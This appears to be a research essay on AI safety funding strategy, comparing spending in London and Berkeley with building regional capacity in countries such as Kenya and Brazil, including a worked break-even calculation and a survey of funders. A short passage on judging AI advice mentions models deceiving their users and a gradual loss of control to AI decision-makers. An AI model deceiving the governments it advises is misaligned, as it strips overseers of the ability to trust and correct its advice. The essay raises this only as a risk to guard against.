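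Leicht rejects much of this approach. He doubts that middle powers can steer American AI development, and he thinks attempts to do so have already backfired. Safety advocates in Washington now have to deny that they want to import European regulation, while those in other capitals look willing to sacrifice their country's interests for a global cause. He would rather they helped their governments resist AI-enabled crime and protect workers' incomes. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

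The two positions overlap more than they appear to. In *Cut Off*, Leicht also wants countries to offer data centres and cheap energy in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests. He disagrees with the Forethought essay mainly over whether countries should make demands about how American companies design their systems.

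Events since April 2026 support parts of both views. Most governments had no say in who received Mythos, as Leicht would expect, but the EU got an offer after talks, which suggests that a large market still gives some bargaining power. Even Europe's power is limited, though. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its governments poorly understand frontier progress. Kenya has far less to bargain with than Europe or South Korea, so Leicht's advice suits it better. Brazil and India could reasonably attempt some of both.

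On either view, the staff should be in place before transformative AI arrives. In Forethought's plan, this is because the leverage is temporary. In Leicht's, it is because a data centre agreement takes years to produce any computing power, but more of his work could still be done after a late start. For example, an adviser who joined the Brazilian finance ministry two years after transformative AI arrived could still help redesign taxes.

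### Legitimacy: what late experts can repair

Governments have good reason to resist rules that a few countries wrote without them. A ministry with no AI experts can't easily tell a real safety measure from a trade barrier. If American officials told Brazil that a model was too dangerous to export, Brazil would have to take their word for it or assume they were protecting American companies. Leicht expects the United States to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, which would make that suspicion hard to dismiss.

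The best documented resistance to foreign AI rules comes from the United States, where, according to Leicht, the label "European-style" has become a liability for safety proposals. If Americans resent rules from Brussels, with which they share many institutions, Kenyans may well resent rules from Washington. The United States can ignore rules it dislikes, but Kenya may adopt them on paper and not enforce them.

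Exclusion can also produce bad rules. Ireri and colleagues compare AI safety testing to the World Health Organization's malaria eradication programme of the 1950s and 1960s, which applied much the same strategy everywhere. The programme succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where countries with weak health systems might have done better to control the disease first. This is evidence about whether a policy fits local conditions rather than whether people accept it, but a policy that doesn't work soon loses support.

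Experts who finish their training after the rules are in place can fix some of the ways those rules suit their country badly. They can explain a rule to regulators, adapt it to Kenyan hospitals, and collect evidence for changing it. But they can't give their country a say in decisions other governments have already made, so how much they can fix depends on whether the agreement allows for revision. A diplomat who secured a compulsory review after three years would make these later experts much more valuable. Securing that review could be a good use of even one well-informed person at the original negotiations.

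Training more experts won't create legitimacy if their government has given them no authority. Ten excellent researchers in Nairobi who are paid by a California foundation don't represent Kenya. They may even make an agreement less legitimate if critics can present them as foreign agents. A smaller group inside a ministry or a public university could do more for legitimacy, although it would probably take longer to build. There is little direct evidence on any of this for AI, so a funder should be wary of any decision that depends on giving legitimacy much weight.

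### When AI can do the experts' work

AI that matched top human experts could write safety tests in Hausa, find weak points in a hospital's network, and draft treaty clauses, probably for a small fraction of an expert's salary. A funder who spent five years training Kenyans to do this work might find that their skills weren't needed.

This is a serious objection to training people for technical work whose results are easy to check. If AI repairs a hospital's software and the software then withstands attack, few people will mind that no Kenyan engineer took part. The objection is weaker where the necessary facts are not written down. Somebody still has to find out which clinics' generators fail, or whether nurses override the computer when it is wrong. AI could help gather that information, but clinics would have to trust the people who asked for it.

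A government also needs people it trusts to judge the advice it gets from AI. If Kenya were negotiating with an American company and took all its advice from that company's model, it would be like sharing a lawyer with the other side. The advice might be honest, but ministers would have no good way to tell.

People can judge advice without knowing more than the adviser. A small team could put the same question to American and Chinese models, test them on past decisions with known outcomes, and ask each to criticise the other's answer. It could also discuss the recommendations with the doctors or farmers they would affect. A minister could then defend the decision in parliament with reasons other than the model's recommendation.

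These checks might fail if the models made the same mistake or were good enough at deception, and an overworked team might simply approve whatever it received. Bernardi and colleagues treat a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as a separate risk. A team of five would be a weak defence against it, but a government without one would have to accept or reject the AI's advice without checking it.

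AI reduces the number of specialists a country needs and changes what they should learn. For deployment, a funder should prefer people who can set up and check automated tests over people who write every test by hand. For governance, people whom ministers already trust will be scarce, and they are also the hardest to develop late. Legitimacy will still require each country's own consent to an agreement, even though AI can explain the agreement in any language.

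### When one country or company dominates

In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026). Two weeks later it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). Local experts are of limited use if a foreign government can suddenly withdraw the systems they work with.

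Leicht expects access to the best models to become harder to get for three reasons. Developers fear that customers will misuse these models or train cheaper copies on their outputs. Computing power is scarce, so foreign customers compete with American ones for it. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will be tempted to use that control for other purposes.

Complete dominance would hurt the governance channel most, because Kenyan or Brazilian negotiators would have nothing that the dominant power wanted. Legitimacy would also matter little if that power could impose its rules by force. Deployment work would keep some of its value. If a government had to accept a faulty system because there was no alternative, its testing unit could still warn hospitals about the faults and suggest ways around them.

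But dominance may be far from complete. ORF Middle East, a policy research centre, reports that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks, at much lower prices than American ones. It advises middle powers to make sure they can change suppliers. Local staff could make this possible by choosing compatible systems and negotiating contracts that let a ministry leave. Leicht argues that such models won't be enough when rivals and attackers have better ones. He is probably right about cyberdefence, but a tax office doesn't need the best model.

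The Forethought essay gives another reason for hope. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the countries that have these other inputs. Leicht has also proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models together. Reed puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Kenya is unlikely to take part in such a project, and no private funder could pay for it, but it would give smaller countries another supplier.

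A funder should also ask whether stronger middle powers would make the world safer. The Forethought essay lists several ways they could. For example, they might keep the failure of one political system from becoming global, or press the United States and China to slow down. The essay also warns that more strong powers could lead to more wars and more reckless competition and make biological weapons harder to control, and that alerting governments to superintelligence could speed up its development. These dangers apply much more to a new frontier developer in Europe than to a hospital testing unit in Nairobi.

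### When early decisions are hard to reverse

Experts who arrive late can't undo some decisions. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, and a country that handed military power to an AI system might be unable to recover it. Laws can also be hard to undo. Leicht attributes some of the success of the EU's data protection law to habits and compliance systems that companies had built before political opposition grew. A Kenyan adviser who gained expertise five years after a similar AI law passed might have to work around it for decades.

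This objection lowers the post-arrival share but not the value of capacity that is ready in time. A funder who expects the first few decisions to last should want Kenyan and Brazilian experts in place sooner, if they can be ready in time. If they can't, the money might do more good in London or Washington, where people can already influence those decisions.

Most decisions about deployment are easier to revisit. A health ministry will have to assess new versions of a clinical system for as long as it uses one, and it can usually let a contract expire. Governance decisions vary, because a treaty with a review clause gives latecomers another chance while a one-off division of access or territory may not. A government that has only one or two advisers when transformative AI arrives could ask them to concentrate on keeping decisions open for later experts to change, for example by refusing exclusive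 contracts or asking for an expiry date on emergency powers.

Legitimacy is harder to recover. An apology and a seat on a committee may satisfy some governments that were left out of the original agreement, but others will have built their own systems or joined a rival group by then. The longer they have relied on these, the more they would lose by joining the agreement.

### How takeoff speed changes the post-arrival share

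Safety capacity that is ready late can do more if takeoff is slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between when an ability first appears, when it is widely used in products and workplaces, and when society visibly starts to change. With earlier technologies, there were often long gaps between these stages. Capable AI could shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment, so history may not be a good guide.

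A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that all of a unit's value comes from decisions its government makes after transformative AI arrives, and that these decisions are equally important and evenly spread over some period. A unit that becomes ready partway through the period can help only with those that remain:

| Period over which decisions fall | Ready 6 months late | Ready 2 years late | Ready 5 years late |
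|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (fast takeoff) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 88% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 years (slow takeoff) | 95% | 80% | 50% |

A policy unit in Nairobi that is two years late therefore keeps most of its value in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. The figures are too high for a unit that would also have done useful work before transformative AI arrived. If that work made up a third of the unit's total value, a figure of 50% would fall to 33%. The figures are also too high if the most important decisions come first, as the arguments about bargaining power and irreversibility suggest. They may be too low for a testing unit, whose work could continue for as long as companies release new systems.

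Fast progress would make adaptation harder even for a unit that was ready on time. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. Five people in Nairobi who could handle one new kind of cyberattack in six months could not also prepare the country for a biological threat and mass unemployment.

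Slow adoption in Kenya wouldn't necessarily give the country more time, either. Ireri and colleagues point out that AI can harm people who never use it. Someone abroad could use AI to write propaganda that reaches villages by radio or text message, and an American company could use AI to make decisions about Kenyan customers without their knowledge.

The share also depends on the kind of capacity. A laboratory in Delhi that had to compete with automated researchers on general alignment research would keep very little at any speed. A unit that tests clinical systems could keep much more. A training programme has an extra delay, because graduates who start from scratch need another one to five years to become capable researchers. If the programme matures two years after AI arrives, the first of these graduates will be ready three to seven years after arrival, which in the four-year case is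 too late for nearly all of them. Short courses for working doctors, inspectors and civil servants would lose much less.

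## How to combine the estimates in a worked calculation

A funder who has settled on a forecast, a maturation time and a post-arrival share can combine them into a break-even multiple. This is how many times more valuable per dollar mature regional capacity must be to match spending in a hub today. If the multiple is 3, a funder should prefer a centre in Nairobi to extra staff in London only if each dollar spent on the centre will do at least three times as much good, once the centre is mature, as a dollar in London.

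The example below uses invented inputs to show how the estimates interact. A funder with a real project should replace every number.

### The set-up

Hub spending is worth 1 at once, whenever transformative AI arrives. Regional capacity takes ten years to mature and is then worth *M* per dollar, counting everything the funder spent while waiting. AI arrives in 2, 8 or 20 years, and two funders disagree about the odds:

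| Transformative AI arrives in | Short-timeline funder | Broad-timeline funder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60% | 20% |
| 8 years | 25% | 35% |
| 20 years | 15% | 45% |

Each date stands for a range of years. The short-timeline funder's 60% is near the top of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues give for the chance of top-expert AI before 2028. The broad-timeline funder's 20% matches the one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years that Ord gives in *Broad Timelines*.

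For each arrival date, let *p* be its probability, *h* the value of hub work if AI arrives then, and *r* the fraction of regional capacity's mature value that the funder gets. A dollar in the hub has an expected value equal to the sum of *p* × *h* over the three dates. A dollar in the region has an expected value of *M* times the sum of *p* × *r*. The two are equal when:

*M* = (sum of *p* × *h*) ÷ (sum of *p* × *r*)

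A funder should add up each option's value across the dates before dividing one total by the other. Dividing separately for each date and averaging the answers gives too high a multiple, because the dates on which regional work achieves almost nothing dominate the average. Cotton-Barratt, whose models compare early and late safety work in a similar way, warns in a footnote that the relevant quantity is the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio.

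### When regional work starts to count

On the harshest assumption, regional capacity has no value before year ten and never gains any if AI arrives first, so it has value only in the 20-year scenario. Its expected value is 0.15*M* for the short-timeline funder and 0.45*M* for the other, so the break-even multiples are 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 and 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.2.

Few regional efforts are like this. A training course or a trusted adviser can be useful years before a research community can renew itself. Suppose instead that value builds evenly over the ten years, so that the region has 20% of its mature value after two years, 80% after eight and all of it after ten. The short-timeline funder's sum becomes:

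0.60 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.47

The broad-timeline funder's sum is 0.77, and the break-even multiples fall to 2.1 and 1.3. (Dividing date by date and then averaging would have given 3.5 and 1.9.)

The two funders disagree much less if value builds evenly. They would then make different choices only about projects with a multiple between 1.3 and 2.1. On the harsh assumption that unfinished capacity is useless, that range is 2.2 to 6.7. Timelines therefore matter most to a funder who makes the harsh assumption.

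A board whose members are split between the two forecasts should average the probabilities, not the break-even multiples. With equal weights, the averaged probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the break-even multiple on the harsh assumption is 3.3. Averaging the two forecasts' multiples, 6.7 and 2.2, would give 4.4, which overstates the multiple the regional project needs.

### Adding value after arrival, and leverage

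Adding a post-arrival share of 0.3 to the all-or-nothing case raises the short-timeline funder's sum from 0.15 to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.405, and the other funder's from 0.45 to 0.615. The break-even multiples are then 2.5 and 1.6.

Tripling the value of hub work in the two-year scenario allows for higher leverage on short timelines. A hub dollar is then worth 3 × 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 2.2 to the short-timeline funder and 1.4 to the broad-timeline funder, and the multiples rise to 5.4 and 2.3.

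This assumes that short timelines raise the leverage of hub work alone, and the funder needs a reason to think so. One reason is that people in the hubs have the close contact with today's leading companies that Forethought describes, and a centre in Nairobi would not. Neglect is a weaker reason, because if the world has barely prepared by 2028, Kenya will be short of experts after advanced AI arrives, just as London was short of researchers beforehand. If the post-arrival value in the two-year scenario is also tripled, the multiples fall to 2.9 and 1.9.

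| Assumptions | Hub value (short / broad) | Regional value as a share of *M* (short / broad) | Break-even, short-timeline funder | Break-even, broad-timeline funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before year 10 | 1 / 1 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Value builds evenly over 10 years | 1 / 1 | 0.47 / 0.77 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Nothing before year 10, post-arrival share of 0.3 | 1 / 1 | 0.405 / 0.615 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
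| As above, hub work tripled in the two-year scenario | 2.2 / 1.4 | 0.405 / 0.615 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| As above, post-arrival value tripled there too | 2.2 / 1.4 | 0.765 / 0.735 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The 2.9 in the last row may be unreliable because it applies a single share of 0.3 to delays of very different lengths. About 70% of the regional value behind it comes from the two-year scenario, in which the centre matures eight years after transformative AI arrives. In the eight-year scenario, the centre is only two years late, so it keeps more of its value. If the most important decisions fall within four years of arrival, a centre that is eight years late keeps none of its value and one that is two years late keeps about half. Replacing 0.3 with 0 and 0.5 raises the short-timeline funder's multiple by almost half, to 3.6 before any tripling, and leaves the broad-timeline funder's almost unchanged at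 1.6. Tripling hub work then raises the multiples to 8.0 and 2.2. Tripling the post-arrival value makes no difference, because the value being tripled is now zero.

A funder with short timelines should therefore not rely on the value a project would have after advanced AI arrives to justify a ten-year project. That value is a much stronger reason to fund a project that would be a year or two late.

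### Which assumption moves the result most

The next table starts from the harshest version and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Short-timeline funder | Broad-timeline funder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Move 10 points of probability from 2 years to 20 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Capacity matures in 7 years instead of 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Value builds evenly over 10 years | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Post-arrival share of 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
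| Post-arrival share of 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Post-arrival share of 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Hub work tripled in the two-year scenario | 14.7 | 3.1 |

The result depends most on the assumption that capacity is worth nothing unless it matures before transformative AI arrives. For the short-timeline funder, a post-arrival share of 0.5 makes the largest change in the table, dividing the multiple by 3.8. A share of 0.3 divides it by 2.7. Letting value build evenly divides it by 3.1, slightly more than adopting the other funder's entire forecast would. Tripling hub work multiplies it by 2.2. For the broad-timeline funder, all these effects are smaller, and when capacity becomes useful matters most. Cutting the maturation time to seven years has a slightly larger effect than letting value build evenly.

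Part of the effect of a seven-year maturation time is an artefact of using only three dates. A project that needs seven and a half years gets full credit in the 8-year scenario, and one that needs eight and a half gets none. A funder whose project is close to such a boundary should use a full distribution of dates, so that the credit falls gradually as maturation time increases.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found much less sensitivity to the odds than the table above shows. He extended the spending model he had built with Corlouer, and mixed a forecast centred on 2027 with one centred on 2039. Changing the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no benefit. In the table, a ten-point change lowers the short-timeline funder's figure from 6.7 to 4.0.

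The two results are compatible. Cook's funder chooses how fast to spend, and being slightly off the best rate loses very little value. A funder choosing between London and Nairobi must pick one, so a small change in the odds can reverse the decision. But the wrong choice loses much value only when the project's true multiple is far from the break-even threshold. In Cook's model, better forecasts helped most when funders were wrongly confident in short timelines and safety was hard.

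The assumption that hub work is worth 1 on every date also needs checking. Cook and Corlouer guessed that safety research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Applying that rate to the hub alone lowers the harsh multiples from 6.7 to 5.6 and from 2.2 to 1.6. This favors the region, because its research would lose value too. They guessed that influence over AI companies fades much faster, with half of it gone in under three years. A hub grant meant to win influence at one company may therefore be worth very little if AI takes 20 years.

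### Whether a project could reach the multiple

Suppose a laboratory in Delhi would do the same research as one in London, equally well, at half the cost, giving it a multiple of 2. On the harsh assumption, it fails for both funders. If value builds evenly, it passes comfortably for the broad-timeline funder and narrowly fails for the short-timeline funder. If hub work is also tripled in the two-year scenario, the break-even multiple rises to 4.7 for the short-timeline funder and 1.8 for the broad-timeline funder, so the laboratory still passes narrowly for the broad-timeline funder. Cheap salaries alone don't satisfy the short-timeline funder in any of these cases.

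A higher multiple has to come from growth or from work that the hubs are not doing, such as testing medical AI for Kenya's government. Ord's example of growth is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. That growth took much longer than ten years. Giving What We Can is also one of the great successes of its kind, so it shows that large multiples are possible but is weak evidence of how often new organisations achieve them.

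### What the model leaves out

The model ignores diminishing returns in the hubs because it gives every dollar there the same value, however much money is already there. That amount may soon rise sharply. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will also become rich enough to make large gifts, although most of their shares are locked up until spring. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for this money, so nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

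Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling research spending makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast, which gives a rough idea of the effect. On the same curve, once total spending has doubled, the next dollar achieves about 62% of what it would have before. If hub spending doubled and regional spending did not, a break-even multiple of 6.7 would fall to 4.1, and a multiple of 2.2 would fall to 1.4. In the version with a post-arrival share of 0.3, the broad-timeline funder's multiple would fall to 1.0, so regional capacity would need no advantage to break even.

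Regional returns diminish as well, perhaps faster. A city with one capable founder may use its first $200,000 very well and have nobody to spend the next million. But a small early grant can be worth more than its size if it creates something for larger funders to expand. The 2026 post *we need unhobbled donors* makes this case for seeding new projects, arguing that the largest new donors will at first choose from existing organisations.

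A multiple per dollar is misleading if staff are scarcer than money. lukeprog (2026) explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. When it hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. At that rate, a grantmaker moves about $136,000 per working day. If a $200,000 grant to an unfamiliar group in Nairobi took five extra days to investigate, it would delay nearly $700,000 of other grants. Founders and experienced managers are scarce too, and a dollar figure leaves out the other work they could have done.

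Some people dispute the shortage. One commenter estimated that the field already has about 50 full-time grantmakers for 1,400 workers, or one for every 28, and doubted that it needed many more. Another named five established organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million. lukeprog replied that an organisation might spend more money usefully and still fall below the funder's bar, which also describes diminishing returns. He added that much of Coefficient Giving's success in starting large new projects has come from founders outside its usual networks. A regional programme would ease the shortage if it found such people, but not if it sent an experienced manager from London to Nairobi.

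The simplest correction is to calculate the multiple twice, once per dollar and once per month of scarce staff time. A project that passes only the per-dollar test suits a funder that has plenty of money and someone local to run the project.

**Correlated failures.** The values of *M* so far assume that the capacity matures. If half of all regional efforts achieve nothing, every break-even multiple doubles. The harsh version rises to 13.3 and 4.4, and the version with a post-arrival share of 0.3 to 4.9 and 3.3. For the broad-timeline funder, this doubling matters more than any change in the sensitivity table.

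Averages also don't show whether projects are likely to fail together. If five centres each have an even chance of surviving, the chance that all five fail is about 3% if their failures are independent. If all five depend on one donor who has an even chance of withdrawing, it could be 50%. The expected number of survivors is two and a half in both cases, but the difference should matter a great deal to a funder who needs at least one working centre. *we need unhobbled donors* describes AI safety funding as extremely concentrated in Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and argues for more donors who would make different bets.

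Hub projects can fail together too, for example if they all depend on AI companies adopting outside researchers' ideas and the companies don't. A Brazilian policy unit that doesn't depend on this has some extra value as a hedge, but a São Paulo laboratory that copies Berkeley's research agenda doesn't.

A failed centre can do harm, but the lowest value it can have in the model is zero. It might give a health ministry false confidence in an unsafe system, or make officials unwilling to meet the next group that wants to discuss AI risk. Suppose half of all centres fail, and each dollar spent on a failed centre does harm equal to a fifth of the good done by a dollar spent in a hub. With a post-arrival share of 0.3, the break-even multiples rise from 4.9 to 5.4 and from 3.3 to 3.6.

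That increase is modest because the example limits the harm to a fifth of a hub dollar. A small grant can do disproportionate harm if it discredits AI safety with the only officials in a country who handle the subject. Hub programmes can also do harm, so a fair calculation would subtract harm from both sides of the comparison. Nobody seems to have measured the rate of harm for either.

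## How funders have weighed the tradeoff

No large AI safety funder has published a calculation like the one above. Funders' calls for proposals, job notices and grant records show that shorter timelines have changed how some of them work. But none of the funders discussed below gives timelines as its reason for backing or turning down a particular region, so any link between timelines and regional funding has to be inferred from what they did.

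### How shorter timelines changed Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving matters most because it is the largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 at $409 million, nearly seven times that of the next-largest funder.

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI. The chief of staff listing in its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* describes projects that would help if transformative AI came before most decision-makers understood how fast it was advancing. Under a 2026 notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the team's staff can make grants, do research, recruit founders, work with companies and invest. Claire Zabel leads the team from Berkeley, and it prefers to hire in the Bay Area and will pay for people to move there. The notice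 sets no rule about where the team's grants should go.

Forethought, by contrast, advises funders to plan for dates nearer 2035. Coefficient Giving may not have decided how much it disagrees. A sample task for another of the 2025 jobs was to write a memo on how much of the catastrophic-risk division's work was a bet on short timelines, and how the division could move toward or away from that bet.

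Shorter timelines also changed how the governance staff look for grants. In May 2026 they said they now spent less time judging applications and more time identifying projects that ought to exist and finding founders for them. They had closed an open call for AI governance proposals to make room for this work. The closing notice on Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, dated January 2026, gives the same account of staff time but doesn't mention timelines.

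Closing the open call probably hurt unfamiliar groups abroad more than established ones in London, because the call let strangers introduce themselves to the funder. But its conditions already favoured established groups. People in any country could apply, but organisations that US law doesn't recognise as charities faced extra checks. Research applicants did better with a track record and an established institution behind them. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the funder discouraged new organisations with several broad aims. That would have counted against a new Nairobi centre that planned to train researchers, advise ministries and test models, but perhaps not against a new unit with a single purpose.

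Coefficient Giving offers two other routes to funding. Project Tailwind, a call for founders launched in September 2026, offers $200,000 to $2 million at the first stage and could eventually provide more than $200 million. An automatic filter rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a team that wanted to test medical AI in Kenyan clinics would have to explain how a failure could become a catastrophe. The second route, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers courses, events, local groups and shared offices. Its examples include AI Safety Tokyo and ML4Good's bootcamps around the world, and it has no regional or timeline criterion. Applicants can expect a decision within about three months.

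Governance staff expected Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, to provide about $1 billion for AI work in 2026, with additional money from other donors. The 2026 job notice gives the same total for AI and biosecurity together, so the AI share may be somewhat smaller.

Coefficient Giving cites timelines when it chooses topics. Its *Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* recommends work on safety frameworks partly because such work could have an impact even if AI arrives soon. These frameworks are AI companies' own rules for handling dangerous models, so the choice of topic probably directs money towards the hubs without anyone having decided against other places. The funder has other reasons for its explicit preferences about place. It wants its US policy specialists in Washington because the people they need to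 know are there, and it has sought a China specialist to support Chinese safety work and cooperation with the West.

### The survey behind its capacity-building grants

The capacity-building team gave away $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff. Bergal defends this spending partly by citing the team's 2023 survey of career influences. The 329 respondents listed their top four influences without prompting, so they could name a partner or curiosity as easily as a programme.

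| Influence | Share who named it | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| MATS, the research fellowship | 2% | 6 |

The respondents were mostly promising newcomers or staff at AI companies and safety organisations, so the results leave out people who tried the same programmes and then did something else. The team was also evaluating its own grants.

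The survey is also old for a field that has grown so quickly. MATS was very new at the time and only six people named it, so the survey is not evidence for or against the team's decision to make MATS one of its largest grantees today.

The survey is an even weaker guide to regions, since the published results don't separate respondents by country. Bergal also profiles eight people whose work she admires, two of whom came through Harvard's AI safety group and one through Oxford's effective altruism group. A group at a university in Delhi might work just as well, but its members would have fewer organisations nearby to join afterwards.

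One of Bergal's observations does favour building capacity outside the hubs. In her team's experience, programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, because meeting others at the same stage makes a new career feel possible. Writing and videos have to meet a higher standard. If she is right, a competent weekend workshop in São Paulo could be worth running even if Berkeley's workshops are better.

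Her team's largest grantees are mostly in the hubs. Of the eight organisations she names, MATS, Constellation and FAR.AI are based in Berkeley, and 80,000 Hours and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre with a shared office, in London. She also mentions university groups, which are more widely spread, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses reach people in many countries.

### How much of the money leaves the hubs

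Coefficient Giving publishes no regional breakdown, but its grant records allow a rough estimate. The sample is two pages of grants from about 2024 and 2025, one from the Open Philanthropy database and one from a list of Open Philanthropy grant announcements. The pages contain 17 grants, worth $22.4 million in total, for AI risk, global catastrophic risks in general, or capacity building in those fields. The table assigns each grant to the place where the recipient or programme mainly works.

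| Location | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Washington | 9 | $14.7 million | 65% |
| Boston and Cambridge | 2 | $1.8 million | 8% |
| Elsewhere | 3 | $3.2 million | 14% |
| Remote, or no clear base | 3 | $2.7 million | 12% |

The three grants in the third row went to Mila, a research institute in Montreal ($2 million); Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students ($652,465); and Good Ancestors, which advocates policies against catastrophic risks in Australia ($580,236). Only Condor Camp is in Latin America, Africa or Asia, and it received 3% of the money.

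These shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Without the Mila grant, the share going elsewhere falls from 14% to 6%. A $6 million gift to a policy centre at RAND, an American research organisation, makes up more than a quarter of the total and appears under Washington in the table, although RAND has its headquarters in California.

The share going elsewhere may also have fallen since. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving disclosed a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research in Berkeley. The grant doesn't appear in the public database, and adding it to the sample would reduce the share to 3.5%. But counting grants by the recipient's location misses the students in Nairobi or Delhi who take BlueDot's courses.

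Other regional grants have been small. Open Philanthropy gave $390,155 for an AI fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, $135,378 for a shared office in Toronto, and $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary for seminars and similar work. By comparison, it gave the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) a single grant of $1,647,005 in March 2025. LISA could put more money to use because London already had more people to fill its office, so the difference in size doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy thought less of Mexico City.

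### The reasons it gives for regional grants

Coefficient Giving usually explains a regional grant by describing the people and institutions it hopes to develop. Its research scholarships in Argentina were meant to support promising people and encourage AI safety research at the university, according to the grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. The second purpose matters for a funder who wants lasting local capacity, because a university with its own research may keep some of the people it trains. The description doesn't cover whether the scholarship recipients would be ready before transformative AI arrived.

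The funder has also offered money to improve people's lives in poorer countries as AI advances, rather than chiefly to prevent a global catastrophe. In 2026 its global health and wellbeing staff offered $10 million to $30 million for research, policy work and field-building on what AI will mean for people in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call excluded projects aimed mainly at building new AI tools. A unit that helped Kenya's health ministry judge foreign AI systems might therefore have had a better chance of funding under this call than under Project Tailwind. Even the full $30 million would be only 3% of what the catastrophic-risk division expected to spend in 2026.

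Coefficient Giving also funded a study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, of ways to help useful AI tools spread in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers considered expert advice to policymakers promising over about five years but found no good evidence that such advice works. Five years is towards the upper end of the three to six years estimated above for a policy group that starts with almost nothing, so a funder with short timelines might reasonably be put off. The researchers didn't make that argument, and Coefficient Giving doesn't necessarily endorse their conclusions.

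They also estimated that donors and aid agencies had committed about $302 million to such tools since 2017, or roughly $33 million a year. Most of it went directly to groups building or running a tool, and very little went to the training, data and institutions that many groups could share.

### Funders with different methods

The Astralis Foundation is the clearest case of a private funder that deliberately chooses which regions to support. It funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance work in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Manifund describes Astralis's aim as funding neglected work, and neither that aim nor the goal of cooperation depends on when advanced AI arrives. By August 2026, Astralis had raised more than $60 million that year and planned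 to reach about $100 million by the end of December.

Other private funders mostly choose by topic or by individual project. The table shows their estimated AI safety spending and how a new regional group could approach them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Route for a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Capacity-building call or Project Tailwind |
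| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Email only, as it takes no unsolicited requests for money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Fast "speculation grants" |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Public appeal |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | General application |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. In 2026 it divided its main round into general, freedom and fairness tracks, and recommended $63 million for 115 grants. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. A Brazilian group could work on any of these, and the priorities neither favour nor exclude groups by location.

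The Long-Term Future Fund was a natural source of first grants. It gave $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the August version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That month it announced that it was closing and would distribute its last $2.8 million or so mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share evaluators. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. The Long-Term Future Fund's sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, was set up to support effective altruism groups and shared services, so it suited a student group in São Paulo better than a laboratory. Neither fund's remit refers to regions or AI timelines.

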